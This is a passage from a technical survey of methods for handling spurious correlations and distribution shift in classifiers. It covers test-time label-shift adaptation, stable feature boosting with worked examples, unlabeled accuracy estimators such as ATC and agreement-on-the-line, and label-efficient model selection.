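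One could instead train an ERM model and a robust one and weight them by how stable their predictions are, but the alterations that SADE uses mostly leave the background recognizable. A classifier that relies on water would give the same wrong answer for both altered versions of a landbird on water, so the weighting would favor it. Treating each label–background pair as a class would suit SADE better, but this again requires group labels in training.

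Several later methods develop the idea of experts for different class proportions:

- *Simultaneous Long-tailed Recognition and Multi-modal Fusion for Highly Imbalanced Multi-modal Data* (2026) uses stability weights on data that combine several types of input. The weights again followed the test mix, but they showed no clear preference when all the experts were trained to handle an even mix.
- *CLEAR* (2026) argues that a single weight per expert is too restrictive and gives each expert a separate weight for each class.
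- *A Square Peg in a Square Hole* (2025) weights the experts separately for each input, according to whether it seems to belong to a common, medium or rare class.

These refinements assume that more varied experts are better, but *VICAL* (2026) says nobody had verified this for long-tailed recognition. In SADE's experiments, adding a fourth expert raised accuracy on the most reversed mix from 53.1% to 55.6%, but accuracy fell to 54.7% with five.

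### Streaming data and a changing mix

Many classifiers receive inputs one at a time, and the mix may drift. SADE can update its weights after every image. On four mixes, this online version stayed within 0.4 points of the version given the whole test set. But each stream had a fixed mix, so the experiment does not show how quickly the weights would adjust to a change.

*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that label-shift methods typically need a batch of test inputs and do not address proportions that change continuously. A simple online form of EM moves the estimate a small step $\gamma$ toward the group probabilities of each new input:

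$$\beta_g\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,\beta_g+\gamma\,q_n(g).$$

With $\gamma=0.01$, the old estimate still has 37% of the weight after 100 inputs from a new mix. A larger $\gamma$ follows the change faster but makes the estimate noisier. The estimate adapts more slowly than the 37% suggests, because the probabilities $q_n$ depend on the outdated mix.

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu, 2025) combines batch and online EM with a Dirichlet prior whose strength is learned along with the class proportions. On CIFAR100 and ImageNet, the batch version reduced the divergence between estimated and true proportions by up to 40% compared with earlier methods, and the online version reduced it by up to 12%.

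In some streams, the order of the inputs is also informative, because a camera that has just recorded a gull is likely to record another. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses such patterns to adjust each prediction. Dividing by the source proportions improved accuracy when the label proportions had shifted but lowered it when they had not, because it removed a preference for common classes that was still correct. TTLSA avoids this loss when its estimate is accurate, because it multiplies the same proportions back in.

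Online EM would work the same way for pairs of label and background, but Hu's experiments estimate class proportions. The step size matters more when a group is rare. If waterbirds on land make up 1% of a stream, a memory of 200 inputs contains about two of them.

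## Using the robust classifier to relearn the spurious feature

Test-time label-shift adaptation requires the background label of every training image. *Stable feature boosting* (SFB), which Eastwood, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, requires only training data from several domains, such as different hospitals. It splits a classifier into a part that uses core features and a part that uses spurious ones. On the unlabeled test set, SFB refits the spurious part using the core part's predictions as pseudo-labels (substitutes for the missing true labels).

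### Why the spurious part must be fitted alone

Write $c$ for the core feature and $z$ for the spurious one. Suppose the core part gives an input the score $a$, so that label 1 has probability $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$. An obvious way to use the pseudo-labels is to add a score $b$ from the spurious part and choose $b$ to make $a+b$ fit them as well as possible. If we draw each pseudo-label at random with probability $\sigma(a)$ for label 1, the expected cross-entropy loss is

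$$-\sigma(a)\log\sigma(a+b)-\bigl(1-\sigma(a)\bigr)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(a+b)\bigr).$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $b$ is $\sigma(a+b)-\sigma(a)$, which is zero at $b=0$. The core part already predicts its own pseudo-labels as well as possible, so the best spurious part is zero.

SFB therefore trains the spurious part to predict the pseudo-labels from $z$ alone. This avoids the trivial answer but doesn't work for all data. Suppose $c$ and $z$ are independent coin flips, and the label is 1 either exactly when both flips are 1 or exactly when $c=1$ and $z=0$. The unlabeled data and the relation between $c$ and the label are the same in both cases, but the relation between $z$ and the label is reversed.

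### The theorem and its three assumptions

Eastwood and colleagues rule out such cases with three assumptions:

- **Stability.** The probability $p(y\mid c)$ is the same in every domain.
- **Informativeness.** In the test domain, $c$ predicts the label at least slightly better than chance.
- **Conditional independence.** Among inputs with the same label in the same domain, $c$ carries no information about $z$. Calibrated ensembles rely on the same assumption.

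Under these assumptions, $p(y\mid c)$ and the unlabeled test inputs together determine the best possible prediction from both features. To see why, let $\tilde y$ be a pseudo-label drawn at random from $p(y\mid c)$, and let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be its accuracy on inputs whose true labels are 0 and 1. Because of conditional independence, these accuracies do not depend on $z$. Therefore

$$P(\tilde y=1\mid z)=e_1\,P(y=1\mid z)+(1-e_0)\,P(y=0\mid z),$$

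and solving for the unknown probability gives the *bias correction*:

$$P(y=1\mid z)=\frac{P(\tilde y=1\mid z)+e_0-1}{e_0+e_1-1}.$$

The refitted spurious part gives $P(\tilde y=1\mid z)$. The accuracies $e_0$ and $e_1$ can also be computed without test labels. $e_1$ is the mean of $p(y=1\mid c)^2$ over the test inputs divided by the mean of $p(y=1\mid c)$, and $e_0$ has the same form for label 0. The correction's denominator, $e_0+e_1-1$, is positive exactly when $c$ is informative.

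With $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, Bayes' rule then combines the two parts:

$$\operatorname{logit}p(y{=}1\mid c,z)=\operatorname{logit}p(y{=}1\mid c)+\operatorname{logit}p(y{=}1\mid z)-\operatorname{logit}p(y{=}1).$$

The last term is needed because the first two each include the overall frequency of label 1. As the unlabeled test set grows, the result approaches the best possible classifier for the test domain, even if the core feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance. With more than two labels, a matrix of pseudo-label error rates replaces $e_0$ and $e_1$.

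Conditional independence is plausible when the core feature causes the label and the label causes the spurious feature. For example, age and genes affect whether someone has diabetes, and diabetes raises blood glucose. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the theorem could be used to add glucose to a model trained without it, using only unlabeled records. In bird photographs, independence fails if gulls mostly appear over oceans and mallards on lakes, because shape and background are then related even among waterbirds.

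### A worked example

In the main synthetic test, both labels are equally common and the core feature matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. The spurious feature matches the label 95% and 70% of the time in the two training domains but only 10% of the time in the test domain.

The core part assigns probability 0.75 to the label it favors. A random pseudo-label is correct if the core feature is right and the draw agrees with it, or if the core feature is wrong and the draw disagrees with it. This happens with probability $0.75^2+0.25^2=0.625$ for each label.

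Now take the test inputs with $z=1$, of which only 10% have label 1. The share with pseudo-label 1 is

$$0.1\times0.625+0.9\times0.375=0.40,$$

and the correction recovers the true value:

$$\frac{0.40+0.625-1}{0.625+0.625-1}=0.10 .$$

The spurious feature now gives odds of 9 to 1 for the label it does not match, while the core feature gives odds of 3 to 1 for the label it matches. The combined prediction is therefore always the label that the reversed spurious feature favors, with odds of 27 to 1 when the core feature favors the same label and 3 to 1 when it favors the other. This prediction is right 90% of the time. The core feature affects only the confidence, but without it there would be no way to learn that the spurious feature had reversed.

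Without the correction, the spurious feature would give odds of only 1.5 to 1. The prediction would follow the core feature whenever the two disagreed, and accuracy would stay at 75%.

The correction also magnifies estimation errors, here by a factor of four. If the refitted part estimates 0.44 instead of 0.40, the corrected value is 0.26, so the odds fall below 3 to 1 and the gain disappears. In general, for a core feature that is right with probability $q$ on two equally common labels, the factor is $1/(2q-1)^2$. It is 25 when the core feature is right 60% of the time, so a weak core feature requires a large test set.

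### Results on five datasets

In training, SFB splits one network's output into a core part and a spurious part. It minimizes the loss of the core part and the loss of the combined prediction, with a separate spurious classifier for each domain. One penalty encourages stability, usually through *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. A second penalty discourages dependence between the two parts given the label. Temperature scaling then calibrates the core part.

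The table gives test accuracy in percent. The PACS column is an average over four test domains.

| | Synthetic | Synthetic, dependent inputs | Colored MNIST | PACS | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.9 | 11.6 | 27.9 | 78.0 | 90.2 |
| IRM | 74.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 78.3 | 90.2 |
| SFB before adaptation | 74.7 | 74.9 | 70.6 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| SFB | 89.2 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 81.2 | 90.3 |

On the synthetic data, SFB comes close to the theoretical 90%. Colored MNIST has the same structure: shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, and color matches the label in only 10% of test images. A classifier trained on labeled test images reaches 89.9% on this dataset. As is usual for Colored MNIST, Eastwood and colleagues used labeled data from the test domain to choose training settings, which favors every method in that column.

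PACS contains seven kinds of object shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with each style in turn held out for testing. Adaptation added 2.1 to 2.9 points in every style. On sketches, SFB beat ERM by 6.4 points, but it was already 4.3 points ahead before adaptation.

On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumors in tissue images from a new hospital, the methods perform similarly. A lower learning rate and early stopping raised ERM and IRM by about 20 points over previously published results, far more than any difference between methods. Enforcing stability doesn't improve on ERM here, and Eastwood and colleagues expect SFB to help only where it does.

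### When color is worth using

Eastwood and colleagues also varied how often color matched the label in the Colored MNIST test set. The second row below shows ordinary pseudo-labeling, which updates the whole IRM network on its own predictions.

| Color matches label in | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 70.6 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
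| IRM with pseudo-labels | 99.6 | 89.4 | 68.7 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 87.2 | 98.2 |
| SFB | 100.0 | 90.5 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 88.7 | 98.9 |

If shape is right 75% of the time, color can improve accuracy only when it matches the label in more than 75% or fewer than 25% of images. Between 25% and 75%, no method can do better than following shape, and SFB stays within two percentage points of IRM. It trails IRM most when color matches the label in 40% of images, scoring 68.4% against IRM's 70.1%.

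Ordinary pseudo-labeling does almost as well as SFB at the extremes, although Eastwood and colleagues write that only SFB can use color without labels. SFB's clearest advantage is in the middle, where color is uninformative and ordinary pseudo-labeling loses about six points.

### Which steps matter

One round of pseudo-labels raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 70.6% to 78.0% without bias correction or calibration. Adding only the bias correction gave 83.4%, adding only calibration of the core part gave 80.6%, and adding both gave 84.9%. Also calibrating the spurious part to the pseudo-labels lowered accuracy to 84.4%. These are averages of three runs with standard errors of two to three points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

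The combined predictions are more accurate than the core part alone, so they can serve as pseudo-labels for another round. Three rounds gave 88.1% accuracy and five gave 88.7%, almost the same as refitting with the true test labels (89.0%). But the new pseudo-labels depend partly on color, which breaks the independence assumption, so the theorem covers only the first round.

SFB's accuracy after adaptation also depends on the core classifier it starts from. With three different stability penalties, accuracy after adaptation was between 88.2% and 88.7%. With a fourth, CLOvE, the core classifier started at 67.0%, and adaptation raised accuracy to only 77.0%, with a standard error of 6.6 points.

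### An experiment that breaks the independence assumption

The second synthetic dataset is meant to violate conditional independence. Its core input is a random bit that predicts the label 75% of the time. Its spurious input is a noisy copy of the label, flipped whenever the core bit is 1, so the two inputs are strongly related among examples with the same label. SFB still reached 88.6% accuracy. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may be weak in the test domain or that a weaker condition may be enough.

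A simpler explanation is that the network receives both inputs, so it can undo the flip and recover the noisy copy of the label. The noise in that copy is independent of the core bit, so the recovered feature satisfies the independence assumption exactly. The spurious input alone carries no information about the label, so a classifier that used only that input would score about 50%. ERM's accuracy of 11.6% suggests that networks learn the recovered feature instead. The experiment therefore shows that SFB can find a suitable feature when the raw inputs are dependent, but not that it works when no such feature exists.

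Eastwood and colleagues argue informally that, for real violations, the correction usually still improves the spurious part's own predictions. When the pseudo-labels are more accurate on one class than the other, the decision threshold shifts. The correction removes the average gap in accuracy but not its variation with $z$. This argument does not cover the combined prediction, which needs accurate probabilities as well as correct labels.

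Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution*, applied the theorem to graphs such as molecules. Adding the refitted spurious part clearly helped on two molecular datasets but made little difference on two others. They name the assumption of conditional independence as the key limitation of their method. Their version of the combination rule adds the last term, whereas Bayes' rule subtracts it, although adding a constant to every score does not by itself change the AUROC they report.

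### Errors in the core classifier

SFB uses the core part's confidence to form pseudo-labels, to estimate their accuracy and to weigh the two parts. Suppose the core part in the worked example is still right 75% of the time but its confidence is 0.90. The corrected value is then 0.25 instead of 0.10, so the spurious feature gives odds of 3 to 1 while the core part gives 9 to 1. The combined prediction follows the core part whenever the two disagree, so accuracy stays at 75%.

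Underconfidence can lower accuracy. Suppose the core part is right 75% of the time but its confidence is only 0.60, and the spurious feature matches the label 60% of the time. The correction then overestimates that match rate as 75%, so SFB follows the spurious feature and its accuracy drops from 75% to 60%.

A robust classifier that still uses the background causes another error, because its pseudo-labels are wrong more often when bird and background conflict. The accuracies of the two Waterbirds classifiers compared at the start show the size of the effect. If all four groups are equally common, half the birds on water are waterbirds. Corrected for the pseudo-labels' average accuracy, the estimated share would be 54% with the robust classifier and 64% with the ERM model.

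The ERM model can't serve as the spurious part either, because it also uses the bird's shape, and adding its score to the robust classifier's would count shape twice. SFB needs a classifier that relies on the background alone, such as the second head that ACE trains.

### When the core feature is itself unstable

Unlabeled test inputs show only how often the two features agree, so they can't reveal whether the core feature's relation to the label has changed. If it has, SFB will also misestimate the accuracy of the spurious feature. Suppose the core feature in the worked example is right only 40% of the time in the test domain, while SFB still uses 75%. SFB would estimate that the spurious feature matches the label 66% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. It would then follow the core feature whenever the two disagree, and its accuracy would be 40%.

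A change in label proportions is a milder and more common case, and it changes $p(y\mid c)$. Suppose a bird's shape is three times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. Given that shape, the probability of "waterbird" is 75% when the two kinds are equally common but 25% when only one bird in ten is a waterbird.

*Should Bias be Eliminated?* (Li, Deng et al., 2025) extends SFB to this case. Its method, BAG, divides the label odds given $c$ by the overall label odds in training, which gives a ratio of 3 in both situations in the example. (The paper describes $p(y\mid c)/p(y)$ as constant for each label, which is not quite right, but BAG uses only the ratio between labels.) BAG measures the pseudo-labels' accuracies on labeled source data, and these match the accuracies in the test domain if $c$ depends only on the label. The refitted spurious part then accounts for the new label proportions.

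BAG scored 83.4% on PACS, against 81.2% for SFB. On two larger image collections, it scored 72.0% against 69.6% (Office-Home) and 44.8% against 43.5% (DomainNet). BAG also adds a set of domain-specific classifiers, so these gains do not isolate the effect of the label correction. Its lead over the next-best method was 1.9 points on PACS but only 0.3 and 0.2 on the other two. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify in practice whether a network has separated core from spurious features.

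A feature can also look like a core one but be unstable because another cause of the outcome is hidden. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give an example in which the outcome is a number:

$$Y=C_1+C_2+\text{noise},\qquad X=C_1-C_2+\text{noise}.$$

All the variables on the right have mean zero and variance one. The user observes $C_2$ and $X$, but not $C_1$. $X$ does not affect $Y$, but it carries information about the hidden cause $C_1$. The table gives the mean squared error of the best linear predictors for the original data, calculated from these equations.

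| | Using $C_2$ only | Using $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean of $C_1$ rises by 4 | 18.0 | 5.5 |
| Extra noise in $X$ (standard deviation 4) | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Mean of $X$ alone rises by 4 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

In the second row, a predictor restricted to the true cause does far worse than one that also uses the spurious feature. Zuo and Wang's method learns a rule from many training domains for deciding whether to use features such as $X$, based on summaries of the unlabeled inputs such as their variances and correlations. It does not assume that any feature is stable. The rule improved on fixed choices in simulations and two applications, although the gains were small in one, predicting income from census data.

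The second and last rows show the limit of this approach. Both shifts raise the mean of $X$ by 4 and change nothing else about the observed inputs, but they require opposite choices. Zuo and Wang show that no summary of the inputs can determine the right choice in such cases.

A stable feature may exist but be infeasible to find. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) constructs problems with several training domains and a direction in the input space that predicts the label equally well in all of them. Finding that direction is computationally hard if a simpler prediction problem built into the construction is also hard. SFB would have no core classifier to start from in such a problem.

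## Ranking whole classifiers on an unlabeled test set

Sometimes one classifier has to label the whole test set, because running several takes too many resources or because the candidates are hyperparameter settings or stopping points of a single training method. The usual approach is to estimate each candidate's accuracy from the unlabeled inputs and choose the highest. The COSMOS test with six JTT models also ranked whole models, by counting the inputs assigned to each. The two-worlds argument implies that any ranking based on unlabeled inputs depends on an assumption about the shift.

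### Three estimates from confidence

Let $A_s$ be a candidate's accuracy on held-out source data, and let $C_s$ and $C_t$ be its mean confidence on source and target inputs. Three estimates of its target accuracy are:

1. **Average confidence**, which is simply $C_t$.
2. **Difference of confidences**, which adds the change in mean confidence to the source accuracy: $A_s+(C_t-C_s)$.
3. **Average thresholded confidence** (ATC), which comes from Garg and colleagues. It first finds a threshold $\tau$ that leaves a share $A_s$ of the source inputs above it. The estimate is the share of target inputs above the same threshold:

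$$P_{\text{source}}\bigl(\text{confidence}>\tau\bigr)=A_s,\qquad \hat A_t=P_{\text{target}}\bigl(\text{confidence}>\tau\bigr).$$

Take the two Waterbirds classifiers compared at the start, where majority examples make up 95% of the source and the test mix is even. Suppose the ERM model's confidence is 0.99 on most inputs and 0.65 on the rest, the robust classifier's is either 0.97 or 0.65, and the share of low-confidence inputs in each group equals the error rate. All figures are in percent.

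| | ERM | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 96.9 | 93.8 |
| Mean confidence, source | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| Average confidence, target | 94.7 | 94.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 93.6 | 92.8 |
| ATC | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| True target accuracy | 87.2 | 90.7 |

The first two estimates pick the ERM model and ATC picks the robust one. Each extra low-confidence input corresponds here to a whole error, and ATC counts it as one, but it lowers the ERM model's mean confidence by only 0.34.

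Another advantage of ATC over comparing confidences directly is that each candidate has its own threshold, so an overconfident candidate gets a higher one. With two labels, temperature scaling preserves the order of a classifier's confidences, so it doesn't change the classifier's ATC estimate.

### When thresholded confidence is exact

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC is consistent in a simple model with a spurious feature. The core feature always indicates the right label, and the classifier adds up the evidence from both features. Suppose the core evidence is spread evenly between 1 and 5, and the spurious feature adds 3 on majority inputs, where it agrees with the label, and subtracts 3 on minority inputs, where it does not. Scores for the true label then run from 4 to 8 on majority inputs and from −2 to 2 on minority inputs.

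Half the minority inputs are misclassified, so the source error at a 95% majority share is 2.5%. ATC therefore places the threshold above the least confident 2.5% of source inputs. These all belong to the minority because every majority input has a higher score. At an even mix, 25% of inputs fall below the threshold, and the true error is also 25%.

The estimate stays exact even if the background is strong enough to make every minority prediction wrong, because the conflicting core feature still makes those predictions less confident than majority ones. Comparing the confidence of an ERM model and a robust one could fail in that case. But ATC works only if the classifier puts some weight on the core feature. A classifier that uses only the background is equally confident on every example, so no threshold can separate the groups.

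Real classifiers also make mistakes on majority inputs, which makes the estimate more fragile. Let $u_g$ be the share of group $g$ above the threshold and $a_g$ the accuracy there. The estimate is then off by

$$\hat A_t-A_t=\sum_g\beta_g\,(u_g-a_g).$$

Setting the threshold makes this sum zero at the source mix, but not at other mixes. With 95% majority examples, a share that is 1 point too low on the majority can offset one that is 19 points too high on the minority. At an even mix, the estimate would be 9 points too high, enough to rank the table's ERM model above the robust one.

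In Garg and colleagues' experiments, ATC usually gave the most accurate estimate. On new photographs collected to reproduce ImageNet, its average error was 0.8 points when it used entropy as the score, compared with about 6 for each of the other two. On CivilComments its error was 7.1 points, compared with 11.0 for both. ATC did worse when the test set contained kinds of object absent from training. On Living17, a collection of animal photographs, its error was 11.4 points on new kinds of animal and 4.2 on familiar ones.

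### Agreement between models

The *agreement* of two classifiers is the share of inputs to which they give the same label. One way to estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels is to train it twice with different random seeds and use the agreement between the two copies as the estimate. This overestimates accuracy if both copies learn the same shortcut, because they then make the same mistakes. The agreement between an ERM model and a robust model can't be used to rank them either, because it is the same number for both.

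Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use a large pool of networks. They measure the agreement of many pairs on source and target inputs and fit a straight line after a transformation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target agreement})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source agreement})+b,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. When target accuracy also follows a line in source accuracy, the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. The agreement line, which needs no target labels, can therefore convert source accuracy into an estimate of target accuracy.

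On a new test set for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), the agreement line had $a=0.857$ and $b=-0.205$. For a model with 95% source accuracy, it predicts 88.6% on the new photographs, while the line fitted to true accuracies predicts 87.9%. On six of the eight shifts in the main experiments, both lines fitted almost perfectly, with $R^2$ of at least 0.97. On tissue images from a new hospital, both fitted poorly, with $R^2$ of 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. A poorly fitting agreement line is therefore a sign that source accuracy is a poor guide. The two lines matched only for neural networks, not for models such as random forests.

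When the slope is positive, using the line this way cannot improve on choosing by source accuracy, because the estimates rank the candidates in the same order. An ERM model and a robust one do not both fit such a line, since the ERM model is better at the source mix and the robust model at an even mix. Candidates trained to disagree, such as the two heads of ACE, are also unsuitable, because their agreement partly reflects the training loss.

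### ODP-Bench

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten estimators on 29 test datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The datasets cover artificial blur and noise, new image styles, new cameras and hospitals, changed backgrounds and demographic groups. For each estimator and dataset, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the models' estimated and true accuracies, which is 1 if the two rankings match, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They call an estimator effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeds 0.7.

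Besides ATC, difference of confidences and agreement, the ten include:

- neighborhood invariance, which checks whether a prediction survives small changes to the image;
- the nuclear norm and MaNo, which summarize the whole table of predicted probabilities;
- the dispersion score, which measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in feature space;
- MDE, which uses an energy score computed from the model's outputs;
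- COT and COTT, which compare the predicted labels with the label proportions of the source.

The table shows results for some of the datasets.

| | ATC | Difference of confidences | Neighborhood invariance | Agreement | COTT | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
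| PACS (new styles) | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| CivilComments | 0.81 | −0.10 | not run | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.83 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0.04 |
| CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 | −0.25 |

The last three rows have the lowest averages in the benchmark. Difference of confidences ranked the models well on Waterbirds but nearly in reverse on CheXpert.

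Each of those three test sets contains only one group, chosen in advance as the worst: waterbirds on land, blond men, or women with an illness. Every input therefore has the same label, which violates the assumption of COT and COTT that label proportions change little. When most source images show landbirds, these methods underestimate the accuracy of a model that correctly labels every test image "waterbird". Without these two methods, the average correlation rises to 0.30 on Waterbirds and 0.27 on CelebA, but remains negative on CheXpert, at −0.11.

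The pool of models is also narrow. Each of the three datasets has 30, made from two network designs, three kinds of pretraining for each and five random seeds. Even with 30 independent models, a correlation would have a standard error of about 0.19 if there were no true relation, so ATC's 0.22 on Waterbirds is weak evidence that it can rank models at all. The models were also trained with ERM, so the test does not cover choosing between a shortcut classifier and one trained to be robust. On PACS, models trained with four methods meant to improve robustness to shifts were slightly easier to rank, with average correlations of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.55 for ERM models.

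A high correlation over a whole pool of models does not guarantee a good choice among the top-ranked models. On one part of NICO++, ATC had a correlation of 0.95 over all the models but only 0.46 among the ten it ranked highest.

### Testing the likely cause

Yu and colleagues tested whether the collapse occurs because each test set contains only one label by ranking models on each of the seven PACS categories separately. They used five estimators that do not need varied labels: ATC, difference of confidences, neighborhood invariance, MaNo and agreement. The average correlation for a category ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, with a mean of 0.73. The same five estimators average 0.72 on PACS as a whole but only 0.29 on Waterbirds.

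A test set with one label is therefore not enough to cause the failure. Yu and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations play a key role. This is plausible, but PACS also differs in having more labels, more models and a different kind of shift. A cleaner test would vary only the strength of the spurious correlation within one dataset.

They attribute this to ERM models being overconfident on some groups. For example, these models tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Jones and colleagues, described earlier, similarly found that more confident predictions on CelebA's worst group were more often wrong.

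Overconfidence can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example of shape and background evidence, when the background was strong enough, the ERM model misclassified minority images with a confidence of 0.95, while the robust classifier classified them correctly with a confidence of 0.88. On a test set of such images, average confidence ranks the ERM model higher, even though it relies more on the shortcut. Agreement can fail similarly because models may share the shortcut, and neighborhood invariance can fail because a small change to an image usually leaves its background visible.

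Accuracy on common groups does not identify the better model either. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark of 20 algorithms, a method that matches feature distributions across groups averaged 92.5% accuracy on CelebA but 24.4% on the worst group. Retraining the last layer on group-balanced data averaged 91.9%, with 90.4% on the worst group.

Across the models tested, worst-group accuracy rose with *adjusted accuracy*, the accuracy on an even mix of groups. This is partly because adjusted accuracy is an average that includes the worst group's accuracy. Measuring adjusted accuracy also requires group labels.

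### Choosing with source labels alone

If the goal is high worst-group accuracy, a classifier can be chosen before any test data arrive. *Worst-class accuracy* is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any class, so computing it requires only class labels. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets and compared ways of choosing when to stop training. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy each method loses compared with stopping at the point that is best on the test set.

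| Criterion on validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Highest mean of class accuracies | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Highest AUROC | 2.6 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 3.7 | 10.2 |
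| Lowest calibration error | 11.0 | 20.5 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 24.6 | 17.9 |

Choosing the best-calibrated model was the worst of these criteria, since good calibration overall can hide overconfidence on a small group.

Worst-class accuracy works well when the worst group belongs to a rare class, as blond men do. It may fail when the classes are about equally hard and the minority groups are rare within each class. With 95% majority examples in each class, the ERM model from the Waterbirds comparison has a worst-class accuracy of 95.7% and the robust classifier has 92.7%, so the criterion selects ERM. When each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, ERM has 86.4% and the robust classifier has 89.9%, so the criterion selects the robust classifier. The standard Waterbirds validation set has this even split, which makes the result there look better than it would on data with the training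 mix.

One of the 12 datasets fits this concern. It combines chest X-rays from two hospitals, with 90% of pneumonia cases coming from one and 90% of healthy patients from the other. The loss there was 6.9 points in worst-class accuracy, only slightly less than the 8.2 points in overall accuracy.

A good selection criterion cannot make up for weak candidate classifiers. Yang and colleagues selected models by worst-class accuracy, without group labels for training or selection. Across the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for JTT, and 66.2% for retraining the last layer on class-balanced data.

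Raising worst-group accuracy can also reduce *precision*, the share of predictions of a label that are correct. On CelebA, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but precision for the less precise label fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. A classifier that predicts "blond" more readily finds more blond men but also mislabels more people who are not blond, who are the larger group. A classifier that detects a rare disease more readily would similarly raise more false alarms. This trade-off does not appear in the Waterbirds averages, where retraining the last layer raised both worst-group accuracy (from 69.1% to 91.0%) and precision for the less precise label (from 60.7% to 77.5%).

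### What a few test labels would buy

Any difference in accuracy between two classifiers comes from the inputs on which they disagree, so we can estimate which is more accurate by labeling a random sample of those inputs.

At an even mix, the robust Waterbirds classifier is 3.5 points more accurate than ERM. Suppose the two disagree on 10% of 10,000 test inputs. The robust classifier is then right on 67.5% of those 1,000 inputs. Labeling 25 of them at random and choosing the classifier that is right more often would select the robust one about 97% of the time. Sampling from the whole test set would take about 250 labels to include 25 inputs where the two disagree. The sample must be random, because taking these inputs only from majority groups would favor ERM.

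With many candidates, some disputed inputs are more informative than others. Model Selector, the method of Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, chooses inputs one at a time:

1. Give each candidate the same probability of being the best.
2. Find the input whose label is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the best candidate the most, and ask for its label.
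3. Multiply the probability of each candidate that was right by $1-\epsilon$ and of each that was wrong by $\epsilon$, then rescale the probabilities to sum to one.
4. Repeat until the label budget runs out, then choose the candidate with the highest accuracy on the labeled inputs.

The number $\epsilon$ controls how strongly each label counts. When $\epsilon$ is 0.1, a single label multiplies by nine the odds of a candidate that predicted it correctly against one that didn't, which can settle the choice too early. Okanovic and colleagues found that larger values worked better. They set $\epsilon$ without true labels by testing the procedure on labels made from the candidates' own predictions.

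Experiments on Model Selector covered 18 collections of models, more than 1,500 models in all. It needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest alternative to find the best model, and up to 72% fewer to guarantee a model within one point of the best across all repeated trials. But on Drift, where the target data differ strongly from the training data, it needed 24% more labels than the best alternative to come within one point. None of the experiments measured accuracy on groups defined by a spurious feature.

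Being certain which classifier is best takes far more labels than making a good guess. In the example with 1,000 disputed inputs, no further labels can change the winner once one candidate has been right on 501 of them. Reaching that point would take about 740 labels if the inputs were labeled in random order. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) calls a set of labels that fixes the winner a *certificate*. Across 108 comparisons of four or eight small classifiers, at least two candidates disagreed on an average of 21% of the test pool. Labeling all of these inputs settled every choice based on accuracy.

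They settled none of the choices when the goal was *selective prediction*, in which a classifier answers only when it is confident enough. Kuboyama's measure counts an error more heavily if the classifier is more confident about it, so two classifiers can make identical predictions but differ in quality. If both classifiers agree on two inputs but are wrong about one, the better classifier is the one less confident in the wrong answer. Comparing them therefore requires labels even for inputs on which they agree.

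For this goal, the predictions and confidence rankings alone showed that 20% of the labels would not be enough in 96 of the 108 comparisons. Even with every label known in advance, the smallest certificate (a set of labels that proves the answer) averaged 56–57% of the pool. Accepting a nearly best choice reduces the number of labels needed. In ten tests that compared confidence measures for image networks, finding the exact winner took 68–91% of 10,000 labels, and allowing a difference of 0.0005 in the measure reduced this to 50–67%.
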